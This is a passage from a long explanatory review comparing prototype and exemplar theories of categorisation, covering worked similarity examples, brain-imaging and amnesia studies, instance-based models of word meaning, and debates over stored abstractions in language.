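Smith and Minda's inseparable words show how much difference this makes. Suppose a student gives every letter equal attention and each mismatch halves the similarity. With γ at 1, the exemplar model predicts an accuracy of 0.84 on the prototypes and 0.42 on the exceptions. With equal attention and this γ, the prediction for the exceptions never falls below about 0.39, however much each mismatch reduces the similarity. With γ at 3, accuracy on the prototypes rises to 0.99 and accuracy on the exceptions falls to 0.27. A student who stores only examples can therefore produce the pattern that seemed to require a prototype.

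The exponent also lets the exemplar model explain the change over time. As the words become more distinct in memory, a mismatch reduces similarity more. If the similarity number falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while γ stays at 3, predicted accuracy on the exceptions rises above 0.99. Smith and Minda's own fits of the exemplar model showed sensitivity increasing during training. On this account, the students kept the same strategy throughout while their memories of the words became sharper.

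A defender of prototypes can object that the exponent makes the exemplar model too flexible. In the exponential form of the prototype model, raising similarity to the power γ only multiplies the sensitivity by γ, which adds nothing new. In the exemplar model, it adds a second way to make answers more extreme. A good fit is weaker evidence for a model that can fit more patterns. But an exemplar theorist can reply that the original comparison was unfair because the prototype model could already represent decisive answers. Both points are correct, and better fits to the same fourteen words cannot settle the matter. Smith and Minda's students sorted only words from their training, so the experiment did not test how well the models predict the sorting of new words.

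*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores the idea that summed similarity also explains which items people recognise and how typical they seem. Smith then raised a different objection, arguing that the sum changes too little near the prototype to match how quickly people's judgements of typicality fall away from the centre of a category.

For example, suppose items have six yes-or-no features, and a person has studied the fifteen items that differ from the prototype in exactly two of them. Suppose also that each feature on which two items differ halves their similarity.

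| Features that differ from the prototype | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a stored prototype | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Average similarity to the fifteen studied items | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.18 |

As an item moves away from the centre, it gets closer to some of the studied items and further from others. These changes largely cancel out, so the second row is almost flat. Its first two values are equal, so no exponent could make the prototype more acceptable than an item one feature away.

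The exemplar model can still nearly match the prototype model if it combines blurrier memories with more decisive answers. With a similarity number of 0.7, the prototype's average similarity is 1.29 times that of an item three features away. Raising both averages to the fourth power, which makes the answers more decisive, increases the ratio to 2.8, close to the prototype model's 2.9 at the same similarity number. However, blurring the memories this much is close to averaging them.

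Experimenters could test this explanation, because if memories are blurry, studying an item gives it little advantage over an equally typical new one. The exemplar model would therefore have trouble explaining people who show both a steep fall in typicality and a large advantage for studied items. A single stored average predicts no advantage for studied items, but a mixture of the two models could explain both results. The test should not show the prototype too often, because people might learn it during the test.

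### When people already know the rule

In these experiments, people had to work out the categories from examples. Allen and Brooks (1991) gave their participants a simple rule instead. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* describes how participants trained on some items and then used the rule to sort new ones, but the new items' similarity to the training items still influenced their answers.

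Suppose the rule is that a creature is a swimmer if it has at least two of stripes, horns and webbed feet. During training, someone sees a swimmer with all three. A new creature looks almost exactly like it, even in details the rule ignores, but has only the webbed feet, so under the rule it is a non-swimmer. Allen and Brooks found that resemblance to a single remembered item can override the rule in cases like this.

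A stored average can't easily explain this effect, because the resemblance is to one individual. The definitional view can't easily explain it either, if it says that people who know the conditions for membership just check them. But the finding is about what influences people's answers, and those who answered wrongly might still have agreed, if asked, that the rule was the right standard.

Brooks and Hannah, in *Instantiated Features and the Use of "Rules"*, suggest one way that rules and examples might work together. They point out that the rules people use in everyday life and expert work are usually vague. For example, a rule might include "webbed feet" without specifying how much webbing counts. They argue that such rules mainly direct people's attention to certain features, and that people then learn from examples what those features look like. In five experiments, people gave more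 weight to features that looked like ones from training than to new-looking features that satisfied the rule equally well, whether they had worked out the rule themselves or heard it at the start.

Houser and colleagues asked people only to remember which background scene was home to each of eight cartoon animals. They did not mention that the four animals in one category all lived in forests and the four in the other all lived in mountains. People could still generalise to animals they had never seen, so learning to tell individuals apart doesn't prevent someone from learning their category.

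### Why would a learner change from averages to examples?

Smith and Minda describe a change of strategy but don't derive it from anything more basic. Two recent models are attempts to show that a single learning process could produce it.

MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, assume that people form groups that are as informative as possible about the features of their members. Their program, a version of a 1987 system called Cobweb, arranges the examples it has seen in a tree. Each branch keeps a summary of the examples below it, and each tip corresponds to a single example. When a new item arrives, the program adds it to an existing group, starts a new one, merges two groups or splits one, whichever makes the groups most informative. To classify an item, it combines predictions from many places in the tree,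 so it can use averages and examples together.

When MacLellan and colleagues trained the program on Smith and Minda's words, it put the exceptions in the wrong category at first, made no progress on them for several blocks, and then learned them. This happens because the program calculates probabilities as if each possible letter had already appeared α times in each position of every group, which makes its estimates from small samples less extreme. For a position with two possible letters, a group containing one word gives that word's letter a probability of (1 + α) / (1 + 2α). If α is 2, this is 0.6, while a group of ten words that agree on the letter gives it a probability of 0.86. Large groups therefore outweigh small ones early on. As an exception is repeated, its own group gives its letters higher probabilities, until the program classifies it correctly.

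This explains the change well, but MacLellan and colleagues chose α after seeing what different values did. Below about 0.6, the program gets every word right from the first block, and other values would delay the change until after the last block. For Medin and Schaffer's experiments they used 0.1, which correctly predicts that 1010 is easier than 1110 but would produce no change of strategy on Smith and Minda's words. So far the account shows that one mechanism can produce both kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't predict when people will switch between them. The program also learned the 5-4 cards in about two rounds on average, whereas 13 of Medin and Schaffer's 32 volunteers had not mastered them after sixteen.

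Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, start from the problems people meet in everyday life. They asked a language model, Claude 2, to invent about 10,000 category-learning problems, such as using a food's sodium, fat and protein content to decide whether it is healthy. They then trained a neural network on these problems until it could learn a new category from a series of examples without further changes to its connections. This is called meta-learning, because the network learns how to learn. In most of the invented problems, a weighted sum of the features could separate the categories well and only a few features mattered, as in a collection of real data sets the researchers used for comparison.

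On Smith and Minda's task, the prototype and exemplar models at first described the network's answers equally well, but the exemplar model later described them better. The network therefore reproduced the later part of the human pattern but not the early preference for prototypes. A similar network trained on artificial problems with a hand-specified structure showed no such change. This suggests that experience with realistic problems contributes to the shift, though the comparison doesn't show which property of those problems is responsible.

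Jagadish and colleagues also compared their network with other models on individual answers from a later repetition of Smith and Minda's experiment. They estimated that the network would best describe 32 per cent of people, the exemplar model 24 per cent and a rule-based model 20 per cent. No model best described a majority, even though everyone had done the same task. Some of the disagreement between earlier experiments may therefore come from looking for a single strategy in groups whose members used different ones.

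## Does the brain keep averages, examples or both?

A person's answers often fit the prototype and exemplar models about equally well, so researchers have also used functional MRI to look in the brain for the comparisons described in each model. The scan measures changes in blood oxygen, which researchers use as a sign of nearby nerve activity.

### Looking for a model in brain activity

Researchers first fit each model to one person's answers to estimate that person's attention weights and sensitivity. They then calculate how well the item on each trial matches what would be in memory under that model. This "match" is the sum of the item's similarities to the two prototypes in the prototype model, or to all the training items in both categories in the exemplar model. Finally, the researchers look for brain regions whose activity follows one of these numbers from trial to trial, allowing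 for the few seconds that blood flow takes to respond.

The match can distinguish the models even when the answers can't. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* (Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova, 2020) used cartoon animals with eight two-valued features. The two categories had opposite prototypes, 11111111 and 00000000. People studied four animals from each category, each differing from its prototype in two features. Suppose someone attends equally to all the features and each mismatch halves the similarity.

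| Animal | Probability of "A": prototype model | Probability of "A": exemplar model | Match: prototype model | Match: exemplar model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype of A, not studied (11111111) | 0.996 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Studied member of A (11111100) | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.38 |

Both models predict that the person will usually call both animals "A". But in the prototype model, the prototype's match is almost four times as high as the studied animal's, while in the exemplar model, the studied animal's match is higher.

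### What the scans found

Mack, Preston and Love (2013), in *Decoding the Brain's Algorithm for Categorization from Its Neural Implementation*, scanned 20 people who had just learned the 5-4 categories. The exemplar and prototype models fitted the answers equally well for all but one person. Mack and colleagues used patterns of activity across the whole brain to predict each object's match in each model. The patterns agreed better with the exemplar model in 13 people and with the prototype model in one, and the models tied in the other six. When they tried the method on simulated brain data, it correctly identified the model that had produced them.

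This is good evidence about the 5-4 task, but that task encourages people to memorise. Each person had seen the nine objects 20 times before the scan. In 2018 Bowman and Zeithamova got the opposite result with examples closer to their prototypes. The prototype model fitted reliably better for 73 per cent of people. Activity followed similarity to the prototype in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and in the front part of the hippocampus, which is needed for remembering events.

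In 2020 Bowman and colleagues tried to encourage both kinds of memory in one task. They kept the animals close to the prototypes, but had people watch animals labelled "Febble" or "Badoon" instead of guessing and being corrected. People went through four cycles of study and testing in the scanner, then took a longer final test. The researchers analysed data from 29 of the 40 volunteers. They excluded five of the other 11 because the two models' matches were too alike or the exemplar match barely varied.

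During learning, people classified 83 per cent of the studied animals correctly, compared with 77 per cent of new animals equally far from the prototype. A stored average cannot explain this advantage. In the scans, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the front of the hippocampus followed the prototype match, while activity in parts of the parietal and frontal lobes followed the exemplar match. The exemplar signal was reliably stronger than the prototype signal in the parietal and frontal areas. In the other two regions, the prototype signal was reliable but not reliably stronger than the exemplar signal, so it is less clear that these regions specialise in averages.

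In the final test, only the prototype signals were reliable, and the studied animals no longer had a reliable advantage. Bowman and colleagues suggest that memories of individual animals may have weakened without further study, or that people stopped trying to learn individuals once they heard that the test was the last. But the exemplar signals may still have been present, because a weak signal can easily miss statistical significance with 29 people, and the regions no longer differed reliably in which model their activity matched. The scans also showed no reliable shift from averages to examples during learning, or the reverse.

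Blank and Bayer (2022), in *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations*, gave 62 people a single category of dot patterns and asked whether each new pattern belonged to it. The prototype model was clearly the better fit for 12 people and the exemplar model for 20, and neither was clearly better for the other 30. The overall level of activity in the hippocampus followed neither model. Blank and Bayer then tested whether dot patterns whose similarity scores differed more also produced more different patterns of activity. They found exemplar signals in the hippocampus and moderate evidence against prototype signals there. They also found both kinds of signal within 29 individuals, so the group's mixed results do not come only from combining people who used different strategies.

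More recent studies have not settled the matter. *Linking Subclinical Autistic Traits and Perceptual Category Learning* (2025) found no region that became more active as items became more similar to the prototype, although some visual areas became less active. In *From cognitive abstraction to adaptive behavior*, Chen, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) found that the prototype model best fitted 82 per cent of autistic adolescents in a first session and 71 per cent nine months later, although they had expected the adolescents to rely on examples. Usable scans from 39 people in the first session and 31 in the second showed a prototype signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex but no reliable one in the hippocampus. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether autism, age or something else explains the differences from earlier results.

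The table shows which model each region followed. The column for Blank and Bayer gives the results of their pattern analysis.

| Region | Mack and colleagues | Bowman and colleagues, during learning | Blank and Bayer | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | None reported | Prototype | Unclear | Prototype |
| Front of hippocampus | None reported | Prototype | Exemplar | Neither reliably |
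| Parietal cortex | Exemplar | Exemplar | Both, in different parts | Prototype |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | Exemplar | Exemplar | Prototype | None reported |
| Lateral occipital cortex | Exemplar | Neither reliably | Prototype | Prototype |

No brain region fit the same model in all four studies. The tasks and methods of analysis differed too much to say why, but the results do not support a simple division with averages in one region and examples in another.

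### Classifying without recognising

Damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas can cause amnesia, which makes it hard to form new memories of events. If people classify things by remembering examples, patients with amnesia should find classification difficult.

Knowlton and Squire tested this in 1993, in experiments that Curtis (2017) describes in *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory*. Patients with amnesia and healthy people studied 40 distortions of one dot pattern, the prototype, and then judged whether 84 test patterns belonged to the same category. The test patterns were 40 new distortions, 40 random patterns and the prototype itself, shown four times. The patients did about as well as the healthy group. In a separate experiment, both groups saw five unrelated patterns eight times each and then tried to tell them from five new ones, and the patients did much worse. Knowlton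 and Squire concluded that the brain stores prototypes separately from individual items, and that amnesia damages only the memory for items.

In *Dissociations Between Categorization and Recognition in Amnesic and Normal Individuals*, Nosofsky and Zaki (1998) replied that one store of examples could produce the same results if amnesia lowers its sensitivity. In their model, the probability of answering "yes" in either task is S / (S + k), where S is the test pattern's summed similarity to the studied patterns and k is a threshold that can differ between tasks.

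Suppose that in a healthy person's memory, two unrelated patterns have a similarity of 0.01 and two members of the same category 0.03. Halving the sensitivity replaces each similarity with its square root, giving 0.1 and about 0.17. A pattern's similarity to itself stays at 1.

| Test pattern | S with normal sensitivity | S with half the sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: new member | 1.2 | 6.9 |
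| Classification: random pattern | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Recognition: studied pattern | 1.04 | 1.4 |
| Recognition: new pattern | 0.05 | 0.5 |

If the person sets k so that both kinds of error are equally common, accuracy falls from 82 to 63 per cent in recognition but only from 63 to 57 per cent in classification. Recognition depends on one exact match standing out from the other memories, and lower sensitivity makes it stand out much less. Classification falls less because new patterns have no exact match in memory. A study of a small group of patients could easily miss a drop of six percentage points in classification.

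Nosofsky and Zaki also tested healthy people after different delays, which should lower sensitivity, and the results closely matched those of Knowlton and Squire. Fitting the model to Knowlton and Squire's data gave a best-fitting sensitivity of 5.18 for the healthy group and 2.99 for the patients. So the difference between the two tasks does not require two memory stores.

Smith and Minda (2001), in *Journey to the Center of the Category*, objected that exemplar models underestimate the prototype's advantage. According to Curtis, they also pointed out that Nosofsky and Zaki had taken their similarity values from people who had already learned the category and might have formed a prototype while doing so. When Smith and Minda used physical distances between the dots instead, the exemplar model fitted poorly.

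Curtis answered with a simulation based on MINERVA 2 that did not use people's similarity ratings. The simulated patients had less complete memory traces than the simulated healthy people, which greatly reduced recognition but hardly affected classification. The simulated classification results correlated at 0.94 with the real ones. The same approach only partly reproduced the effects of amnesia on a group of word-memory tasks, so it is not a complete theory of amnesia.

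A patient who classified normally but recognised nothing would be much harder to explain with a single memory store. If the store's sensitivity were so low that a studied pattern seemed no more familiar than an unrelated one, category members would seem no more familiar than random patterns either. E.P., a profoundly amnesic man, seemed to be such a case, classifying almost normally but recognising patterns no better than chance.

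*Learning About Categories in the Absence of Training* (1999) argues that people may not need training to classify the test patterns. In a test like Knowlton and Squire's, more than half the patterns resemble one another, so someone with intact short-term memory could discover the category during the test. By contrast, nothing in the recognition test reveals which patterns the person studied earlier.

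Short-term memory can't explain every case. *A Neural Interpretation of Exemplar Theory* (Ashby and Rosedahl, 2017) describes a patient with amnesia who returned for a second day of a difficult classification task. The patient did not remember the first session, but started the second slightly better than a healthy person did. This is only one patient and one comparison. The evidence against a single memory store would be stronger if a group of patients reliably classified patterns as well as healthy people but recognised the same patterns only at chance, in a test that could not teach them the category.

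How people learn categories also depends on the materials. *Memory Processes in Classification Learning* (1994) reports that patients with amnesia learned to classify dot patterns normally but were severely impaired at learning to classify paintings by three Italian Renaissance artists. One artist's paintings may not resemble a single visual average as distorted dot patterns do, so people may need to remember particular paintings to classify them.

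### What a brain signal says about storage

The studies of amnesia also show that activity in a brain region during a task does not prove that the task depends on that region. Hippocampal activity may track similarity to a prototype while people classify animals, yet patients with hippocampal damage can classify dot patterns almost normally. *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* (2026) finds strong evidence that the hippocampus contributes in some way to category learning, which is a weaker claim than that it stores the prototypes.

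A signal that fits the exemplar model also does not prove that the brain stores separate examples. Ashby and Rosedahl built a network that makes exactly the same predictions as the exemplar model without storing any example separately. Each of its sensory units responds most to one stimulus and less to similar ones. When a member of category A appears, each unit's connection to an "A" neuron grows in proportion to the unit's response. A later test item activates the unit tuned to it, and the strength of that unit's connection reflects the item's summed similarity to all earlier members of A. A scanner that measured the combined activity of the "A" and "B" neurons would therefore detect an exemplar signal, even though the network stored only running totals.

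Activity could be higher for the prototype even if the brain had stored only examples. As Bowman and colleagues acknowledge, a prototype may emerge only at retrieval, as it does in MINERVA 2. A region could also respond only to examples from the category the person chooses, rather than from both. In that case, if each mismatch multiplied similarity by 0.7, the prototype in the cartoon task would have a summed similarity of 1.96, compared with 1.72 for a studied animal.

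Reviewers of the study by Bowman and colleagues pointed out that the two signals are also hard to separate when they rise and fall together. Among the people included in the analysis, correlations between the two models' matches ranged from −0.73 to 0.82, with an average size of 0.32. Bowman and colleagues included both matches in the same statistical analysis and found the same pattern when they used only people with weaker correlations. The reviewers also suggested that an exemplar signal in a visual area might reflect similar shapes rather than knowledge of the category.

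These scans can therefore show that activity in different regions follows different comparisons, but not whether the brain stored an average or calculated one during the test. To investigate this, researchers could ask people after training to sort the same animals into new groups. People who had stored only the two original averages would not have enough information to work out the averages of the new groups.

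## Can word meanings be built from remembered uses?

People learn many words without meeting the things those words describe. Most of what people know about democracy, for example, comes from hearing and reading about it. They could still get a word's meaning from memory if they remembered past uses of it along with the surrounding words. The question, as with dogs or dot patterns, is then whether the meaning comes from an average of those uses or from the individual uses.

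### One vector for each word

The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". Programs called distributional models apply this idea by giving each word a vector based on the contexts in which it appears in a large body of text.

Latent semantic analysis (LSA), from 1997, starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each document. It then compresses each word's row into a vector of about 300 numbers, keeping the patterns that account for most of the variation. Two synonyms can have similar vectors even if no document contains both, because they occur in similar documents. The program word2vec, from 2013, trains a small neural network to predict a word from its neighbours, such as "milk" from "drinking" and "glass". Words that fit the same contexts, such as "milk", "juice" and "wine", get similar vectors.

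Jones (2018), in *When does abstraction occur in semantic memory*, compares learning a word's meaning with learning a category. Each context is an example, and the word is the category label. A model that keeps one vector per word replaces all the examples with a single summary, so Jones classes nearly all distributional models as prototype models. He finds this odd because he thinks categorisation research has settled in favour of exemplar models. The evidence on categorisation is more mixed than that, but words with several senses give a separate reason to doubt that one summary is enough.

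Suppose a program has five sentences containing "bank". Four also contain "loan" and "money", and one contains "river" and "mud". If we record whether each sentence contains "loan", "money", "river" and "mud", each financial use is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the river use is (0, 0, 1, 1). The average of all five is (0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), which matches no actual use of the word. Distributional models usually compare vectors by their cosine, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they share no neighbouring words. The average has a cosine of 0.97 with the financial use and only 0.24 with the river use, so the rarer sense has almost disappeared.

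According to Jamieson, Johns and colleagues (2018), in *An Instance Theory of Distributional Semantics*, more than half of English words have several senses, and some senses are usually much more frequent than others.

### Coffee, tea and milk

Context also matters for words with only one sense. In 1983 Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben asked people how typical various drinks were as beverages. With no context, people ranked coffee first, then tea, then milk. They gave the same order after reading about two secretaries gossiping over a drink during their mid-morning break. But after reading about a truck driver having a doughnut and a drink at a truck stop, they put milk ahead of tea.

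A single prototype of "beverage" can explain the first order if the prototype is close to coffee and tea resembles coffee more than milk does. It can't also explain the second, because being at a truck stop doesn't change which drinks resemble each other.

Hintzman reproduced the reversal in MINERVA 2 by adding four context features to each trace. He made up five categories, each with a prototype (like coffee), a slightly altered pattern (like tea) and a heavily altered one (like milk). Memory held four traces per category: the prototype once in context A and once in context B, the slightly altered pattern in A, and the heavily altered one in B. He then tested the simulation on new patterns that resembled the stored ones. The table shows the percentage it classified correctly.

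| Test pattern resembles | No context | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype ("coffee") | 94.5 | 94.0 | 90.8 |
| Slightly altered pattern ("tea") | 88.0 | 89.8 | 68.3 |
| Heavily altered pattern ("milk") | 79.5 | 45.0 | 87.5 |

In context B, the "milk" pattern overtakes the "tea" pattern, although the traces do not change. Adding context to the cue gives more weight to traces from that context. Traces from the other context still contribute, since a simulation that ignored them would have scored about 20 per cent on patterns tested in the wrong context.

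Hintzman measured correct sorting rather than typicality, and he built into the simulation the fact that "milk" occurs in context B. The simulation therefore shows that remembered episodes are enough to produce a reversal, but not that people produce it this way. A defender of prototypes could propose a separate average for drinks at truck stops, but the possible contexts are endless, and people would need to have formed the right averages in advance.

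### Meaning as an echo

In 2005 Peter Kwantes applied MINERVA 2 to real text. His model kept the table of words and documents that LSA compresses, and did the blending only when someone presented a word. Jamieson and colleagues developed this approach into what they call the instance theory of semantics. It works in four steps:

1. Each word gets a long list of random numbers, so that no two words start out similar.
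2. Each document, which can be as short as a sentence, leaves one trace, which is the sum of its words' lists. "The dog bit the mailman" becomes "dog" + "bit" + "mailman", because the model leaves out very common words.
3. A word serves as the cue, and the model retrieves an echo as MINERVA 2 does, with the cosine as its measure of similarity. If the cue has two words, the model multiplies their activations, so only traces that contain both words become strongly active.
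4. The echo is the meaning of the cue, and two words are similar in meaning if their echoes are similar.

The cue "bank" activates the traces of all five "bank" sentences equally, so the echo contains four parts "loan" and "money" to one part "river" and "mud", the same mixture as the average. With the cue "river bank", the echo consists almost entirely of the river sentence, because the financial traces don't contain "river".

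Jamieson and colleagues represented a two-word cue in LSA by adding the two words' vectors. If the vector for "river" is (0, 0, 1, 1), adding it to the average for "bank" gives a sum whose cosine is 0.83 with the river use, but still 0.55 with the financial use. Adding "river" moves the sum towards water, but the sum still includes the same mixture of uses from "bank".

The theory still involves some blending at encoding, because each trace is a sum. Like Hintzman's feature lists, a trace doesn't record who bit whom, and the trace of a long document that used "bank" in both senses would mix them.

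### Tests on rare senses

Jamieson and colleagues first used a made-up language of 24 three-word sentences, such as "man smash plate" and "woman stop car". The word "break" had three senses, because it could replace "stop" (which also covered "brake"), "smash" or "report". They generated 20,000 sentences and gave them to both the instance model and LSA. When the senses were equally common, both models placed "break" equally far from the three other verbs. Both also moved it towards the matching verb when it appeared with "car", "plate" or "story".

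They then made the vehicle sense four times as common as each of the others. The instance model placed "break" alone nearest to "stop", but still moved it towards "smash" when the cue included "plate". LSA failed to pick out the rarer senses. It also placed "break" alone closer to "smash" and "report" than to "stop". A weighted average should be closest to the most common sense, so some other feature of LSA, perhaps the way it weights or compresses the table, must have contributed to the failure.

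Jamieson and colleagues also tested the instance model on a large collection of real English texts, first checking that it could group words by topic. Words from the same topic (finance, science or sport) had an average cosine of 0.27, compared with 0.07 for words from different topics. LSA averaged 0.42 and 0.00, but its values varied much more within topics.

They then turned to a 1976 experiment in which people saw three strings of letters in a row and decided whether each was a word. People recognised "money" faster after "save" and "bank" than after "river" and "bank". Jamieson and colleagues compared the model's echo for the first two words with its echo for the third. The echoes were more similar in the 144 cases where the first two words suggested a sense that fit the third than in the 288 where they suggested the wrong sense. The same was true when they separately analysed the six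 ambiguous words with the most dominant main sense and the six with the least dominant one.

They reported that LSA passed the overall test but failed to retrieve the less common senses. That comparison is now doubtful. According to a July 2019 correction, the last figure in the journal version, *An Instance Theory of Semantic Memory* (2018), contained an error. The error invalidates the conclusions about LSA and another single-vector model, BEAGLE, but not those about the instance theory. The figure probably concerns the test on real English. If so, the best evidence that single-vector models fail outside a toy language no longer holds.

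The test was also rather easy to pass. "River" is related to "boat" whatever "bank" means, so a model could get "river", "bank", "boat" right without using "bank". A harder test would use a context word that indicates one sense of "bank" but isn't itself related to the third word.

### Does a word need every remembered use?

A program could also store several vectors for each word, one for each sense, as Joseph Reisinger and Raymond Mooney proposed in 2010. This resembles categorisation models that store a few clusters, and it would solve the problem with "bank". Jamieson and colleagues left comparing their model with such models to later work, so their tests do not show that a speaker needs a record of every use. As with MINERVA 2 itself, a large enough composite could also preserve which words occurred together.

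One practical advantage of keeping every use is that it preserves exceptions, which are common in language and tend to be lost in a summary. Jones cites work from 1999 in which Walter Daelemans and colleagues found that programs for labelling words in text handled new cases better when they kept unusual examples instead of discarding them.

The drawback is that the model must compare each cue with everything it has stored. Jones accepts that this would be hopeless for a search engine, where users want an instant answer, but replies that it need not be inefficient for a brain, which might activate all its traces at once. He also considers the objection that storing everything is cheating, since a model with all the data can always work out a meaning when it needs one. He answers that the theory makes a bold claim about people, which is that they may have no separate store of word meanings.

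### Steering between general and specific

People can also choose how broadly to interpret a word. They can treat "cat" as close to "tiger" for some purposes and to "animal" for others. In *Controlling the retrieval of general vs specific semantic knowledge*, Crump, Jamieson and colleagues (2020) asked whether the instance theory could explain this, and first found a flaw in the theory.

They made up a language with 100 words and ten topics. Each topic used fifteen words and shared five with each neighboring topic. They generated 5,000 sentences, each about one topic. Because they had designed the language, they knew exactly how similar any two words should be. Two words are similar at the first level if they occur in the same topics, and at the second level if they resemble the same words, even if they never share a topic.

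The instance model matched the second level better than the first, which made its meanings too general. For example, "surgeon" might resemble "teacher" because hospitals and schools both have "staff". Sharper retrieval gave the first level relatively more influence but worsened the overall match, because each echo then depended on fewer sentences.

Using the echo as a new cue makes the meaning even more general. The first echo for "surgeon" contains "staff", so the second brings in more sentences about schools, and eventually every word has the same echo. Hintzman used repeated retrieval to clean up a blurred category name, but Crump and colleagues used an exponent of 1 here, so the closest matches got no extra weight.

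To make a meaning more specific, they subtracted part of the second echo from the first, which removes some of what the word shares with distant topics. With the right amount of subtraction, the model matched the first level best, but subtracting too much made the match worse again. Storing only the unexpected part of each new sentence had almost the same effect.

Crump and colleagues admit that subtraction is less familiar in everyday thinking than one idea leading to another, though learning from surprise is well established. They tested the method only on the made-up language. With an exponent of 1, a single table of word pairs could produce the same echoes, so these results don't depend on keeping the sentences separate.

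In *Instance memory models as a general computational framework for exploring language processing*, Johns, Jamieson and colleagues (2025) treat the single experience as the basic unit of knowledge, with general knowledge emerging when many memories respond together. They argue that this could supply a mechanism for usage-based linguistics, which holds that people learn a language from the particular things they hear and say.

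### Do speakers store only examples?

The boldest version of this view covers grammar and pronunciation as well as word meaning. In *Against stored abstractions*, Ambridge (2019) argues that children learn a language by storing the examples they hear. To say or understand something new, they draw an analogy with many stored examples, giving more weight to those that resemble the new case in ways that matter for the task.

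Ambridge first argues that no abstraction covers exactly the right cases. A concept of "table" broad enough to include both pool tables and tables of data is hard to define without including chairs too. Splitting it into narrower concepts helps, but it is hard to say where to stop. The past tense raises a similar problem, since English speakers say "netted" and "bet" but not "setted". He also argues that people's behaviour shows traces of particular examples. For instance, speakers prefer new word forms that resemble ones they already know, and they do better with sequences of words they have heard often.

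The second argument shows that people store examples, but they could store abstractions too. The first argument is stronger for word meanings. Someone who has heard people call both kinds of table "tables", and chairs "chairs", doesn't need a boundary that covers every case. It is harder to see how stored examples explain judgements about new sentences, because the explanation then relies entirely on analogy.

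In *Syntax and the failure of analogical generalisation*, the linguist David Adger gives the example "Anson kept the picture in the shed", which can mean either that Anson stored the picture in the shed or that he held on to the picture that was in the shed. A learner also knows pairs such as "Jill liked the picture" and "Which picture did Jill like?" By analogy, "Which shed did Anson keep the picture in?" should have both meanings, but it has only the first.

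According to Adger, on the second meaning "in the shed" is part of the phrase "the picture in the shed". English speakers can't form a question by taking a word out of a phrase like this. They also reject "Which shed did Anson keep the picture that was in?" So the right analogy is with a sentence that looks different, and a learner could find it only by already representing how the words group into phrases.

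Adger makes a related point about possessives. Children hear at most two in a row, as in "my neighbour's cat's tail", but adults accept "my neighbour's friend's mother's cat's tail". To extend the pattern, a speaker must treat "my neighbour" and "my neighbour's cat" as the same kind of phrase, although they look different.

This is the problem of Hume's white globe, which resembles the black globe in one respect and the white cube in another. When Ambridge writes "for the task at hand", he assumes that speakers know which respects matter. He could reply that each stored sentence includes its phrase structure, much as Hintzman's traces include relations such as "has as parts". But then the stored examples would already be partly abstract, and he would have to explain where the structure came from. Adger's examples concern grammar, so they don't show whether simpler analogies are enough for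 the meanings of single words.

Another commentary, *What does a radical exemplar view not predict?*, points out that people reason with hierarchies of concepts, and that some categories stay difficult even after much practice. Exemplar models also predict that categories are harder when their members are easily confused, so the second objection is weaker than it seems. Schuler, Kodner and Caplan (2020) reply that brains and machines can store examples, but that forming categories and storing abstractions is also fundamental to what they do. *How are exemplar representations transformed by encoding, retrieval, and explicit knowledge?* (2020) suggests that remembering may itself produce abstractions, because people distort examples as they reconstruct them.

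Ambridge changed his mind in *Abstractions made of exemplars* (2020), where he agrees that the choice between examples and abstractions is largely false. He now thinks people store the examples they hear, subject to attention and forgetting, and also re-represent them at several levels of abstraction when they use language. He still regards textbook categories such as "determiner" (words like "the" and "a") as rough, human-readable descriptions of what people learn.

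This answers the objection that analogy needs some abstract structure, but it doesn't explain how learners arrive at the right structure. He cites neural networks trained on text, including BERT and GPT-3, as models of the process. These networks learn by adjusting shared connections and don't store each sentence separately, so they fit his claim about levels of abstraction better than his claim that people store the examples.

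## What can a blend of examples not explain?

Someone who knows the words "pet" and "fish" also understands "pet fish", and could understand "striped pet fish" without having heard it before. In *The red herring and the pet fish* (1996), the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore use this ability to argue against both prototype and exemplar theories of concepts. They argue that people can think endlessly many thoughts only because concepts are compositional, meaning the content of a complex concept depends solely on its parts and how they fit together. They conclude that concepts can't be prototypes, because prototypes don't combine this way.

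### Pet fish and striped apples

The psychologists Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith published the standard example of what a blend of examples can't explain in 1981. A guppy is a very typical pet fish, but it isn't a typical pet, because people can't stroke it, or a typical fish, because people don't usually eat it.

Osherson and Smith were criticising fuzzy set theory, which grades membership in a category from 0 to 1. In this theory, a thing's membership in a combined category is the lower of its memberships in the two parts. If a striped apple is an apple to degree 0.3 and striped to degree 0.8, it is a striped apple only to degree 0.3, even if it is a perfect example of one. It is also "not an apple" to degree 0.7, so it is "an apple that is not an apple" to degree 0.3, although nothing can be both.

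No other formula based only on these degrees would work either. Osherson and Smith described a shape halfway between a circle and a square. It is as good a circle as it is a square, but it is a much better "round square" than "round circle". A formula that used only the degrees would have the same inputs for both phrases, so it would have to give both the same rating.

People must therefore combine what the concepts contain. *Combining Prototypes* (Smith, Osherson and two colleagues, 1988) proposes a way to do this for an adjective and a noun. Suppose the prototype of an apple has 25 votes for red and 5 for green. In "green apple", the adjective moves all 30 votes to green and makes colour more important. Laurence and Margolis (1999) report in *Concepts and Cognitive Science* that the model's predictions for phrases such as "long vegetable" correlated on average 0.70 with people's typicality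 ratings. But in this model the adjective changes only one attribute, whereas people know that wooden spoons are also larger than metal ones and that cooks use them for stirring, not eating.

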